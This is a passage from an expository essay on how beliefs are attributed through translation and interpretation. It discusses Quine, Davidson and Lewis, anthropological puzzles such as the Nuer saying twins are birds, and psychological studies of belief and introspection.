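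The linguist could point twice at the same rabbit, a minute apart, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to rule out stages, because the two moments belong to different stages. But the question contains a foreign expression that the linguist has translated as "is the same as", and someone who translates it differently will draw a different conclusion:

| | Manual A | Manual B |
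|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | Rabbit | Rabbit stage |
| The linking expression | Is the same as | Is a stage of the same animal as |
| Answer when the linguist points twice at one rabbit | Yes | Yes |
| Answer when the linguist points at two rabbits | No | No |

Both manuals predict every answer. In his thesis of *indeterminacy*, Quine argues that with enough adjustments of this sort, translators could produce two complete manuals that fit everything people say or would say in any circumstances, yet give incompatible translations of many sentences.

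Translators can be wrong about when people assent to "Gavagai", and more evidence will correct them. But where the two manuals differ, Quine thinks there is no "objective matter to be right or wrong about". He thinks becoming bilingual would not help, because two bilinguals could speak both languages identically and still translate between them differently.

Quine offers no pair of complete rival manuals, explaining that building the second would mean repeating the whole work of translation. That is a fair excuse, but it leaves the strongest part of his thesis without an example.

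### Peoples who seem illogical

The anthropologist Lucien Lévy-Bruhl once held that some peoples have a "prelogical mentality" and accept contradictions, and Quine asks what could show this. Suppose a translator reports that people accept a sentence of the form "p and not p". By the tests described above, a word means "not" only if it turns sentences that people accept into sentences they reject, and a word means "and" only if people who accept the whole accept both parts. So the translator has probably mistranslated one of those words.

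Quine writes that "wanton translation can make natives sound as queer as one pleases." A Spanish speaker who says *No hay nada* seems, word for word, to say that there isn't nothing, but a sensible translator takes *no* and *nada* together as one negative. We interpret other English speakers the same way. When someone answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume they are taking the question in two senses rather than contradicting themselves. Quine's general rule is that the more absurd the belief a translation attributes to a speaker, the more we should suspect the translation, because beyond a certain point a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker.

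A translator can go too far in making speakers sound logical. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski avoided attributing contradictions to the islanders he studied by translating the same term differently in different places. Another anthropologist, Edmund Leach, protested. With enough such freedom, a translator could make anyone sound logical. Quine limits this freedom by allowing that if a whole community firmly accepts a sentence that translates as "All rabbits are men reincarnate", the translator may keep the strange belief when avoiding it would make the dictionary and grammar much more complicated. But he doesn't say how much complication is too much.

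### Holding belief steady

Donald Davidson took over much of this procedure and asked more directly how it could reveal beliefs. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) gives the example of two friends watching a ketch sail by. Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. One friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged where the mast is, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch.

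His friend can work this out easily because he already understands everything else the speaker says. A radical interpreter starts out knowing only which sentences a person holds true, and when. Since that depends on both what the sentences mean and what the person believes, the interpreter has to work out two unknowns from one known. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, quote Davidson's solution, "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied".

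Davidson holds belief steady with the *principle of charity*, the rule that an interpreter should take speakers to be largely right and consistent. The term comes from the philosopher Neil Wilson, who proposed that we take a name to refer to whatever makes the most statements containing it true. The interpreter notes when a person holds a sentence true, looks for what is true at those times and not at others, and tentatively treats that as the sentence's meaning. If people accept a sentence when the coffee is ready and reject it when it isn't, the sentence probably means that the coffee is ready. The interpreter then looks for rules that build such meanings out of the parts of sentences, because people can make endlessly many sentences from a limited stock of words.

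Some sentences will still come out false. The interpreter can accept those errors if they are easy to explain, for instance by poor light, but otherwise has to revise the translation. In the posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) gives more weight to agreement about general regularities than about particular cases, and more to agreement about what anyone can see than about what is hidden.

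Links between sentences also help the interpreter. Suppose a learner says "That's a cow" when facing a bull. She may have made a mistake, or she may use "cow" for both sexes, and that sentence alone can't settle which. But an interpreter who also knows her word for an udder may be able to tell whether she treats having an udder as a reason to call an animal a cow. If she withdraws the remark when she notices that this animal has no udder, she probably means by "cow" what other people mean and was wrong about the animal.

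Davidson insists that interpretation requires charity, the assumption that speakers are mostly right. An interpreter who assumed that speakers are mostly wrong could not choose among the countless wrong beliefs they might have, and so could not choose a meaning for anything they say. Disagreement makes sense only if the two sides agree on enough else to be talking about the same thing.

### From preferences to degrees of belief

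We can know which sentences someone accepts without knowing how confident they are or why they act as they do. In a 1980 essay, Davidson tried to bring meaning, belief and desire into one theory.

Davidson began from the work of the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had shown how to work out from a person's choices among bets how much they want each outcome and how strongly they believe it will happen. This strength, called a *degree of belief*, is a number from 0 to 1. But an experimenter who offers bets has to describe them in words, and so assumes that people understand the words as the experimenter does. Davidson says that experimental results have repeatedly challenged this assumption. So he proposed to start from something simpler, which of two sentences a person would prefer to be true, before the interpreter knows what either means.

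The mathematics comes from another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey. Write des(s) for how desirable a person finds it that sentence s be true, and P(s) for the person's degree of belief in s. The desirability of a sentence is the average desirability of the different ways in which it could be true, each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is. The sentence "s or not-s" can be true in two ways, so:

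des(s or not-s) = P(s) × des(s) + P(not-s) × des(not-s)

A sentence like "s or not-s" is a tautology, which is true whatever happens. Nobody has any reason to care whether it is true, so Jeffrey gives it a desirability of 0. Since P(not-s) is 1 − P(s), this gives:

0 = P(s) × des(s) + (1 − P(s)) × des(not-s)

Solving for P(s) gives:

P(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not-s))

Suppose des(s) is 3 and des(not-s) is −7. Then P(s) = 1 / (1 + 3/7) = 0.7. To check, (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × −7) = 2.1 − 2.1 = 0.

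The result makes sense if s means "The shop is open". This person would be mildly pleased to learn that it is open and very disappointed to learn that it is shut. People react that way when they already expected it to be open, because expected good news changes little. If the figures were reversed, with des(s) at 7 and des(not-s) at −3, P(s) would be 0.3. The interpreter can do this calculation without knowing that the sentence is about a shop. If the person does not care either way, both desirabilities are 0 and the formula cannot determine P(s), so the interpreter has to combine the sentence with others the person does care about.

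Nobody can observe numerical desirabilities directly, but preferences reveal how degrees of belief compare. If a person would be equally glad to find either of two sentences true, but would mind more if the second turned out false, the person must think the second more likely. For instance, if both sentences have a desirability of 3, and their negations have −3 and −7, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7. With enough comparisons of this kind, an interpreter can build up a numerical scale, though more than one set of numbers will fit.

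So far the interpreter has needed to recognise negations and tautologies, which seems to require knowing some of the language. Davidson shows that the interpreter can identify these from preferences too. A person cannot consistently prefer both s and not-s to a tautology, because the formula would then give a probability above 1 or below 0. Suppose the interpreter finds a word that joins pairs of sentences, and assumes that the truth of the joined sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. If the person's preferences always follow a certain pattern based on this restriction, the word must mean "not both". The interpreter can then use it to define the other logical words, for example defining "not s" as "not both s and s".

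Once the interpreter knows a person's degrees of belief, the interpreter can begin Davidson's earlier method. This involves noting which events raise or lower the person's confidence in which sentences, and which sentences the person treats as evidence for others. Knowing what the person treats as evidence is especially useful for interpreting words about things nobody can see.

Davidson called all this a conceptual exercise and did not claim that people understand each other this way. Even so, the exercise starts from a psychological attitude, because an interpreter has to be able to tell that someone prefers one sentence true. It is hard to see how to offer a choice between two sentences without explaining the choice in words. Davidson answers that an interpreter who has misidentified the preferences will end up with nonsense and so discover the mistake. Quine relied on the same kind of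 check for "Evet" and "Yok". The answer is reasonable as long as people's real preferences are consistent enough for nonsense to stand out. Davidson admits that tests seldom show perfect consistency, but adds that they don't show many absurd departures from it either.

### Everything physical about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the American philosopher David Lewis allows the interpreter far more evidence. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his body is doing, his physical history, and how he would respond if things were different. From these facts we must work out what Karl believes and wants, and what his words mean. Quine had ruled out part of this evidence. He wrote that looking deep into a speaker's head would be "inappropriate even if feasible", because he was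 interested in the usage that speakers share rather than how each brain produces it.

Lewis proposes six principles that a correct interpretation of Karl should satisfy, at least roughly:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given his evidence and upbringing |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
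| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of each other |
| Generativity | A limited and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of all his sentences |
| Manifestation | He is normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason to hide it |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

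Lewis thought that Davidson's method relied too much on language. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, with speech as only one part of it, and only then ask what his words mean. This matters for people like the father who lied about the shop. An interpreter who begins with the sentences he seems to accept may start from a lie, and is much more likely to detect it by also considering where he walks.

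On this account, experiments can supply some of the evidence for interpretation rather than compete with it, because the physical facts about Karl include how he would behave in any experiment. The principles connect that evidence to beliefs. Brain scans can be used as evidence too. But Lewis wants the principles to consist of common sense, because he thinks a definition based on specialist findings would no longer be a definition of belief. He also makes little use of the internal evidence he allows. The physical facts include which of Karl's internal states cause which others, but none of the six principles is a direct rule for drawing conclusions from these causal relations.

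Lewis was asking how the physical facts could settle the facts about Karl's mind, not how anyone could discover those facts, so he did not intend the principles as practical instructions either. Later, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", as though Karl were the only being of his kind.

### Does charity put the interpreter's beliefs into other people's heads?

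An interpreter who assumes that speakers are mostly right has to judge what is right, and can only use their own opinions to do so. In its crudest form, this rule leads to bad translations. Suppose that an interpreter asks a man about a foreign sentence on twenty days, while both of them look at the front of a shop. The interpreter also knows that on some days the shop trades through a back door with its shutters down. The figures are invented:

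| Situation | Days | The man's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shutters down, shop shut | 12 | Yes |
| Shutters up, shop open | 5 | No |
| Shutters down, shop trading at the back | 3 | Yes |

The man is right on all twenty days if the sentence means "The shutters are down", and on seventeen if it means "The shop is shut". An interpreter who simply counts true answers will choose the first translation. But most of us would also think the shop was shut if we saw the shutters down and didn't know about the back door.

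In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a repair, the *principle of humanity*. Under this principle, interpreters should prefer the translation on which a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected with each other and with the world much as ours are. People can then be wrong where we would have been wrong in their place, so the three mistakes no longer count heavily against "The shop is shut". To decide between the translations, the interpreter can show the man the customers at the back door and ask again. If he now answers "no" while the shutters are still down, he was talking about whether the shop was shut.

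Lewis builds a similar repair into his version of charity, on which Karl should share our basic values and way of learning from evidence, but not necessarily our conclusions. Davidson also leaves room for errors that the interpreter can explain. All three still rely on the interpreter's own idea of a reasonable response to evidence. Lewis answers the complaint that this is only our opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a good answer to anyone who wants an interpreter with no standpoint, but it is less reassuring about people whose upbringing has changed how they reason. Lewis accepts that Karl may not have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, just as he may have learned to like raw eel, and says that we should therefore not apply the principle too strictly.

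The objection holds for one kind of conclusion. An interpreter who assumes that people are largely reasonable in order to translate them cannot then cite the translations as evidence that they are reasonable. That would be circular in the same way as Whorf's argument from the Apache sentence, although the conclusion would be that people are alike rather than different. Quine saw this problem and wrote that nobody can tell how much of a translator's success comes from a real likeness of outlook and how much from ingenuity or luck. He was not sure that the question made sense.

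More specific conclusions are safer. If the man at the shop had gone on answering "yes" at the back door, the interpreter would have had to give up the translation "The shop is shut". The interpreter uses charity to choose which translations to test, but charity does not guarantee that any particular one will pass.

### Whorf's own English

Davidson used charity to argue against the idea that people with very different languages might think in ways we could never grasp. His remark about Whorf's use of English targeted the claim, which he attributes to Whorf, that Hopi and English cannot "be calibrated".

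Davidson's full argument, which does not depend on finding a mistake in Whorf, begins by supposing that two people have different systems of concepts only if their languages cannot be translated into each other. If we could not translate a language at all, we would need some reason to think that its speakers were saying things, and that much of what they said was true. But we explain what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by translating it. For example, "*Schnee ist weiss*" is true if and only if snow is white. Without any translation, Davidson argues, we cannot make sense of the idea that these people have a largely true view of the world that differs from ours.

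He then turns to languages that we can translate only in part. An interpreter can find the places where translation fails only after translating a great deal successfully, and so finding a great deal of agreement. Where people still seem to differ from us, we can say either that they have a different concept or that they have a different belief, as with the man who said "yawl", and no evidence forces us to choose. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs differed radically from ours. He doesn't conclude that everyone shares one system of concepts, because he thinks that if we cannot make sense of there being several, we cannot make sense of there being one.

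This is a serious problem for anyone who says that Hopi thought is wholly inaccessible to English speakers, but it is less clear that Whorf said so. In the passage Davidson quotes, Whorf says that people can draw different views of the world from the same evidence, but he makes an exception for those whose languages resemble each other or "can in some way be calibrated". This allows that calibration may be possible.

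Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't rule out smaller differences. Davidson grants that something easy to say in one language may be hard to say in another, and that we can understand local failures of translation against a background of success. The experiments on linguistic relativity require only differences of this kind. We can explain in English that some Zuni speakers put yellow and orange in one category, and that Greek speakers talk of "a big night", but this doesn't show that English speakers remember the same colours or make the same mistakes about time. Quine thought that talk of deep differences in thought usually reflected the indeterminacy of translation, but he made an exception for the colour words that Lenneberg and Roberts had compared. A researcher can discover the difference in colour words by recording which colours prompt people to assent to which words, without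 first deciding how to translate the rest of the language.

### A missing method or a missing fact?

If two interpretations of a person can fit all the evidence, either the interpreter's method is too weak to find the right one, or there is no single right one to find. Quine held the second view.

Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. He agrees with Quine that knowing when whole sentences are true does not settle what their parts refer to, so "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" may both be acceptable. He also agrees that sometimes no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly and several are equally good compromises, as may happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he does not believe that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ on what a person believes. If someone proved that his six principles allowed this, he would conclude "that we have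 not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a creed and gives no argument that the missing constraints must exist.

Quine would probably reply that an added constraint may only record a translator's preferences. He admits that linguists tend to translate short words as names for whole, conspicuous things, and he thinks this is sensible, but he denies that it is a law about how people speak. An experiment would not easily change his mind. Suppose researchers found that people look longer when two rabbits go behind a screen and only one is there when the screen drops. This would suggest that they keep track of rabbits as lasting things, but someone who does that can still use a word for rabbits' stages, so the result is compatible with both manuals. To choose "rabbit", we would also have to assume that people give their shortest words to the things they track most readily. This assumption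 about how words relate to minds is plausible, but looking times alone cannot establish it.

In the rabbit example, the choice between manuals matters little, because both lead us to expect the same behaviour from the speaker. Davidson compares indeterminacy to being able to give a weight in grams or in ounces. If all cases were like this, we could infer beliefs from words without worrying about indeterminacy, because the rival interpretations would be two ways of recording the same facts. Quine makes the bolder claim that two manuals could translate the same sentence into two English sentences, one true and the other false, provided that no experience would lead anyone to accept either. Such a case would matter much more, but he doesn't give one. Dolan (1967) argued that the thesis does not follow from the analysis Quine gave to support it.

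*Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that the radical interpreter's goal is out of reach because the interpreter is allowed too little data. Someone could accept that and still think speakers mean something definite. Whether there is a further fact about which interpretation is correct depends on what beliefs are. If a belief is a stored internal state, as representationalists think, two interpretations could fit all of a person's behaviour while only one matches what is stored. If interpretationists are right, there is no fact beyond the best interpretations that could decide between them. So indeterminacy alone cannot prove interpretationism, because anyone who believes in stored states will attribute the tie between interpretations to a lack of evidence.

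### Is belief whatever the best interpretation assigns?

Interpretationism has more direct arguments in its favour. Children learn what words mean, and how to talk about beliefs, from what the people around them say and do. It would be strange if the beliefs they learn to recognise were something nobody could detect in ordinary life. The view also explains why charity works. If a man's supposed beliefs had no connection with what he saw, wanted or otherwise believed, we would have no reason to call them beliefs. And we can predict what our neighbours will do from their beliefs and desires while knowing almost nothing about their brains.

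Critics answer that this confuses how we find out about beliefs with what beliefs are. For example, we use a thermometer to check a child for fever, but the fever is not the thermometer's reading. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes how Davidson takes up the position of a radical interpreter whenever he asks what belief is, and questions how strong the resulting arguments are.

An interpretationist can reply that doctors have a separate account of what a fever is, while nobody has a comparable account of belief. If a scientist announced that a certain pattern in Karl's brain was his belief that the shop is shut, we would ask why we should think so. The scientist would have to cite the same connections that an interpreter uses, namely that the pattern appears when Karl sees the shutters down and makes him go elsewhere when he wants milk.

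The reply is strong, but it doesn't show that outward behaviour is enough. Suppose an operator in another town controls a lifelike puppet's movements and speech by radio. The puppet talks sensibly, avoids puddles and goes to the shop when the milk runs out. The interpretation that best fits its behaviour gives the puppet beliefs and desires that actually belong to the operator. Anyone who opened the puppet and found the receiver would give up that interpretation, however well it had predicted what the puppet did. Lewis's evidence would include the receiver, but his six principles do not require that a person's own internal states produce the behaviour. An interpretationist who wants the right answer about the puppet needs such a principle, and applying it requires looking inside.

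## What does a statement that seems absurd show about the speaker's beliefs?

Quine advised interpreters to suspect the translation before attributing an absurd belief to a speaker. This advice is little help when the translation seems right. The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, told the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard that a twin is a bird. He spoke their language and did not think he had mistaken the words. In 1894 the German explorer Karl von den Steinen reported that the Bororo of central Brazil say "We are red macaws". Lévy-Bruhl took the Bororo to mean that they really were people and macaws at the same time, and made this a famous example of prelogical mentality.

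A speaker could mean such a sentence in at least four ways:

| Reading | "A twin is a bird" | "We are red macaws" | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal belief | Twins are animals of the same kind as guinea fowl | The Bororo are a kind of parrot | Speakers deny the obvious consequences, such as feathers |
| Metaphor | Twins are like birds in some respect | The Bororo are like macaws in some respect | Speakers reject "like" and insist on "are" |
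| Ritual classification | Twins and birds have the same standing in religion | The Bororo and macaws have the same standing in religion | Custom treats the two no more alike than any other two things |
| Half-understood formula | What our elders say about twins is true, whatever exactly it means | What our elders say about us is true, whatever exactly it means | Speakers agree on what follows from the sentence and rely on it in practical matters |

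### Twins and birds

Evans-Pritchard's own evidence in *Nuer Religion* (1956) counts against the first two readings. The Nuer spoke of twins as birds "as though it were an obvious fact", and they did not mean that a twin is merely like a bird. But they also didn't claim that twins have beaks or feathers, and Evans-Pritchard warned readers not to take the statement more literally than the Nuer did.

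His explanation is closest to the third reading. As Bishop (2020) summarises it in *E Evans Pritchard the animistic religion and culture of the Nuer*, the Nuer think that things belonging to God belong in the sky, and that a twin is a person of the sky and a child of God. Birds belong to the sky because they fly, so twins share with birds a relation to God that other people lack.

Evans-Pritchard also reported that the Nuer laid dead infant twins in the fork of a tree, where birds rest, instead of burying them like other infants. This custom is evidence independent of what the Nuer said, and it makes it less likely that "twins are birds" was only a figure of speech. English speakers who call a friend a night owl don't treat her like an owl. But the custom can't show whether the mourners had a clear idea of how twins are birds or were doing what their elders had always done.

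### Red macaws

The anthropologist Christopher Crocker went back to the Bororo to find out what they meant by "We are red macaws", and his *My brother the parrot* (1977) treats the remark as a metaphor. According to the anthropologist Dan Sperber's summary of the findings in *On Anthropological Knowledge* (1985), only Bororo men say this, and Bororo women keep red macaws as pets. The Bororo trace descent through mothers, and a husband goes to live with his wife's family, so men depend on women in important ways. The Bororo also think that both men and macaws can get beyond the women's world through contact with spirits. Crocker concluded that the men were commenting ironically on their own position.

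Scholars had discussed the sentence for some eighty years, but they could not have learned any of these facts from the words alone. The most useful fact is that women don't say it. If the Bororo thought that their whole people were macaws by nature, we would expect women to say so too. The metaphor explains why only men make the remark and why they choose a bird that women keep.

Crocker reads the Bororo remark about macaws as a metaphor, but he contrasts it with other statements that sound just as absurd and that the Bororo mean literally. Even the metaphor depends on their belief that men and macaws really deal with spirits.

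### A dragon two days' walk away

In August 1969, while Sperber was living among the Dorze of southern Ethiopia, an old man called Filate asked him to kill a dragon. Filate said it had a heart of gold and a horn on the nape of its neck, and lived two days' walk away at most. He was neither senile nor drunk, and he was evidently not speaking metaphorically, since he wanted the animal dead.

Sperber's explanation, first published in 1982, starts with a more ordinary case. Bob hears on the news that "stagflation" has become the main problem of Western economies. He believes it, but he isn't sure whether the word means a stagnant inflation or a combination of inflation and stagnation. Sperber concludes that Bob has accepted an idea he only half understands, rather than the belief that one or the other is the main problem. Suppose the journalist meant the combination and was wrong, but a stagnant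 inflation really is the main problem. Bob would feel that he had been mistaken, even though "one or the other" would be true. Sperber compares the half-understood idea to an address without a street number, which narrows down where someone lives but does not identify the house.

People can't fully check a half-understood idea against what they already know, because they can't work out everything that follows from it. Sperber therefore thinks that they store it inside another belief, such as "What the elders say about twins is true", rather than as a plain fact like "There are cows". This outer belief can be reasonable if the elders have proved trustworthy. Someone who holds it can sincerely repeat that twins are birds, object when others question the claim, and argue about what it means, without expecting a twin to lay eggs. Sperber (1997) later restated this view in *Intuitive and reflective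 beliefs*, using "reflective" for beliefs that people hold because of other beliefs about their source or the arguments for them, and "intuitive" for plain ones.

One could object that Bob does believe something definite, namely whatever economists mean by the sentence, and just understands it badly. That would change how we describe the content of his belief, but he still couldn't draw the conclusions an economist would.

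Sperber applies his proposal to the Nuer using Evans-Pritchard's warning that they don't mean "a twin is a bird" literally. He argues that if they don't, the statement can't be a plain fact for them, because there is no such thing as a non-literal fact. But the Nuer may use their word for "bird" in a wider sense that includes other things belonging to the sky, much as some English speakers use "fish" to include whales. The statement would then be a plain fact to them, and they would understand it completely. An interviewer could test this by asking several Nuer what follows from the statement. If they gave the same answers, that would favour the wider sense, while disagreement, or the reply that their ancestors knew, would favour Sperber. He says that people often reply in this way about their traditions, but he gives no such replies from the Nuer.

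Sperber also argues that if a belief would be irrational as a plain fact, that is a reason to think people hold it in the other way. This argument relies on the principle of charity, so he can't also cite its result as evidence that people's plain beliefs are rational. Other anthropologists have objected on different grounds. Sharp (1987), in *giant fish, giant otters, and dinosaurs*, discusses creatures that members of a Chipewyan community in Canada talk about, and complains that Sperber treats the brain too much like a computer. According to Cognition and Culture's *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, Maurice Bloch thinks that people can hold half-understood beliefs intuitively, without reasoning or trust in a source.

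The most persuasive part of Sperber's essay may be his account of what he told Filate. He said that he had no gun, and that foreigners might be good at killing dragons but were no good at tracking them. Anyone who overheard him would have concluded that he believed in dragons. He was trying to get out of hunting one without hurting Filate's feelings or seeming a coward. He left this part of the conversation out of his diary entry about the visit.

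### Does "belief" name anything the Nuer have?

Evans-Pritchard wrote that the Nuer language has no word that could stand for "I believe". In *Belief, Language, and Experience* (1972), Rodney Needham asked what anthropologists mean, then, when they write that the Nuer believe something. Sperber, whom Needham taught at Oxford, says that few anthropologists have explained what they mean by "belief" and calls Needham the most notable exception.

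The report is informative only if "believe" refers to a state that both the Nuer and the reader can be in. English speakers use the word for trusting a friend, accepting a creed and supposing that it will rain. Needham argued that the word does not refer to a distinct kind of conscious experience, and that people can live together without a concept of belief. He therefore saw no reason to list belief among the states that all human beings share, writing that it "does not constitute a natural resemblance among men."

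The Nuer's lack of a word for belief shows little on its own, because people can be in a state that they have no name for. Needham's point that no distinctive experience accompanies belief is stronger, but it counts against only some accounts of belief. Dispositionalists and representationalists never expected such an experience, since a sleeping person can believe that Paris is the capital of France without having one. The point is a more serious problem for the sentence "The Nuer believe that twins are birds", which leaves open whether the Nuer hold this idea as they hold that cows eat grass, or as a Catholic holds the doctrine of the Trinity.

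The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen and his colleagues have tested whether ordinary speakers notice this difference. With Larisa Heiphetz and Casey Landers, he found that Americans tend to say that people "think" matter-of-fact things and "believe" religious ones. *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021), by Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann, extended the work to Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. Participants chose verbs to complete sentences about other people's views. In these four countries and the United States, they tended to use different verbs for religious and matter-of-fact views. Their choices still tended to differ when only the context around a view changed, so they were not simply matching verbs to topics.

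These results partly support Needham, because they suggest that "The Nuer believe" merges two attitudes that many speakers distinguish. They also count against his more sceptical conclusion, since speakers of unrelated languages make a similar distinction. But inferring two states of mind from two verbs repeats Whorf's reasoning. The studies establish only how people describe each other's attitudes, and even that depended on interpretation, because someone who knew each language first had to choose a suitable pair of verbs.

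Sperber had already written that even if people talk about witches exactly as they talk about cows, other tests might show that they treat the two ideas differently. Anthropologists seldom had evidence from such tests. They tended to combine what people said in rituals, in court, in conversation and in reply to the anthropologist's questions, and present it all as a single view of the world.

### A God who has to finish one prayer first

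Christians, Jews and Muslims commonly teach that God has no limits. Barrett and Keil (1996), in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, tested whether people use this idea when they follow a story. Of the 18 university students who did both parts of the first study, 17 said on a questionnaire that God knows everything, can read minds and can do several mental tasks at once.

The students also listened to eight short stories. In one, a boy catches his leg between two rocks in a river and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, but before long God pushes one of the rocks and frees him. Students then had to say whether certain information had been in the story. One item was that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. The story doesn't say this, and a God who can do many things at once would not need to finish answering one prayer before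 answering another. Students answered 86.2% of the ordinary items correctly, but only 38.8% of those about God.

The correct answer to every item about God was "no", so anyone inclined to say "yes" would have done badly. Barrett and Keil therefore asked 13 other people to rewrite four of the stories in their own words, without any questions to prompt them. Of the 52 new versions, 26 gave God some human limitation, such as being unable to hear two birds over the noise of a jet. Only two added anything to make clear that God has no such limits.

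Poor memory doesn't explain the errors either, because people also made them with the printed stories in front of them. In this version, different groups read about different characters. The table gives their accuracy on items about the main character as a share of their accuracy on ordinary items:

| Main character | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| Superman | 46.1% |
| God, after instructions to think of God as radically different from a human | 55.9% |
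| God | 62.2% |
| God, after rating statements about God's powers | 76.6% |
| Three invented beings with similar powers | 92.5% |

Barrett and Keil argue that the wording of the stories can't have forced readers to imagine a limited being, since they made few such mistakes about the invented beings. They conclude that people have at least two ideas of God, one for stating their theology and another for following events. We would expect this if "God has no limits" were what Sperber calls a reflective belief, one that people sincerely state but seldom reason with.

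The scholar of religion Peter Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, thinks that the stories did prompt the errors. He points to the words "though" and "before long" in the story about the boy. "Though" implies that answering a prayer far away might have been expected to delay God, which makes sense only if God is in one place or can do only one thing at a time. On this view, people who inferred that God finished the first prayer had understood the wording correctly. One participant wrote that the story "suggests" that God can't listen to more than one prayer at a time, and went on to compare God with Santa Claus. That remark is about the story and doesn't commit the participant to any belief about God.

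Westh replies to the point about the invented beings that readers could consult a written description of the beings' powers throughout, which gave them a strong reason to resist the wording. Readers who had only rated God's powers had a weaker reason. He suggests repeating the experiment without words like "though", which would be a fair test. Ethnography also gives him some support. In myths, the Maasai of East Africa describe their god as a person who once lived among people, but in hymns they identify the same god with the sky or the earth. What people say about a god may therefore depend heavily on the kind of speech they are using.

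Many of the students were atheists or agnostics who answered on the assumption that God exists, so the experiment was about how people think of God, whether or not they believe in one. It also required a good deal of interpretation beforehand. To tell which answers conflicted with the doctrine that people professed, Barrett and Keil had to find out from theologians what God is supposed to be like and recognise that believers usually regard phrases such as "the hand of God" as metaphors.

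### What the dead can do

The Vezo, a fishing people on the west coast of Madagascar, tell their ancestors before they go on a journey. They expect to fall ill if they break an ancestral taboo. A dead relative may appear in a dream to complain that her "house", meaning her tomb, is dirty. An anthropologist could easily report that the Vezo believe people survive death. But when a Vezo child's mother dies, adults stand the child in front of the coffin and say, "Do you see, that's your mother, she is dead."

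The anthropologist Rita Astuti had known one Vezo village since 1987. In *What happens after death*, she explains why she didn't just ask people that question. In earlier research on how children come to resemble their parents, what Vezo adults said had differed considerably from the knowledge they used to make predictions about new cases.

Astuti and the psychologist Paul Harris told each of 56 children and adolescents and 46 adults one of two stories about a man's death (*Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, 2008). The "corpse" story was about the man's illness and death, and the "tomb" story was about an elder whose family builds his tomb. Everyone then answered seven questions about the dead man's body, such as whether his heart beats, and seven about his mind, such as whether he knows his wife's name.

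On average, people who had heard the corpse story said that 12.1 of the 14 functions had stopped, compared with 9.9 for the tomb story. This table shows how many said that everything had stopped:

| | Corpse story | Tomb story |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 8 to 17 | 46% | 4% |
| Adults | 35% | 17% |

The difference among adults is only about four people, but the difference among the younger group is large. Both groups also said more often that the mind continues than that the body does. Adults were more likely than children to say so, and in a second study seven-year-olds consistently said that body and mind both stop. So the Vezo seem to understand death as the end of life first and learn about the ancestors' minds later. That fits Sperber's view that people take such ideas from others, and it is evidence against the theory that, until they learn some biology, children naturally assume that minds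 survive death.

Astuti concludes in *Ancestors and the afterlife* that the Vezo believe in some contexts but not others that a person's spirit survives death, and that not all of them believe it. Another explanation is that the stories changed what people took the questions to be about. After the corpse story, "Does he know his wife's name?" sounds like a question about a dead body, and after the tomb story it sounds like one about an ancestor. Someone could consistently answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Astuti and Harris say that both stories left people free to think of either the body or the ancestor. Each person heard only one story, so the results don't show any individual giving conflicting answers. Even so, a visitor who had only watched the rituals would not have guessed that about a third of the adults who heard the corpse story would say that nothing of the man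 was left.

Astuti's years in the village also affected which answers she and Harris could use. They had asked whether the dead man dreams. But the Vezo meet their dead in dreams, and many children thought they were being asked whether living people might dream of him. A researcher who didn't know this could have counted a child's "yes" as a belief that the dead go on dreaming. Astuti and Harris left the question out of their analysis.

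## How much do direct answers reveal about what people believe?

Astuti and Harris had to set aside one of their questions because many Vezo children misunderstood it. A pollster who asks Americans in English whether unemployment has risen doesn't have to worry about translation, but the answers still may not show what people believe. People don't always know what goes on in their own minds, and when they do, they may prefer to say something else.

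### Four identical pairs of stockings

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In a supposed consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

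In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name a detergent, and the researchers expected that pair to make them think of "Tide". Eight such cues raised the average share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the word pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

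People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read a version without it predicted almost the same effect.

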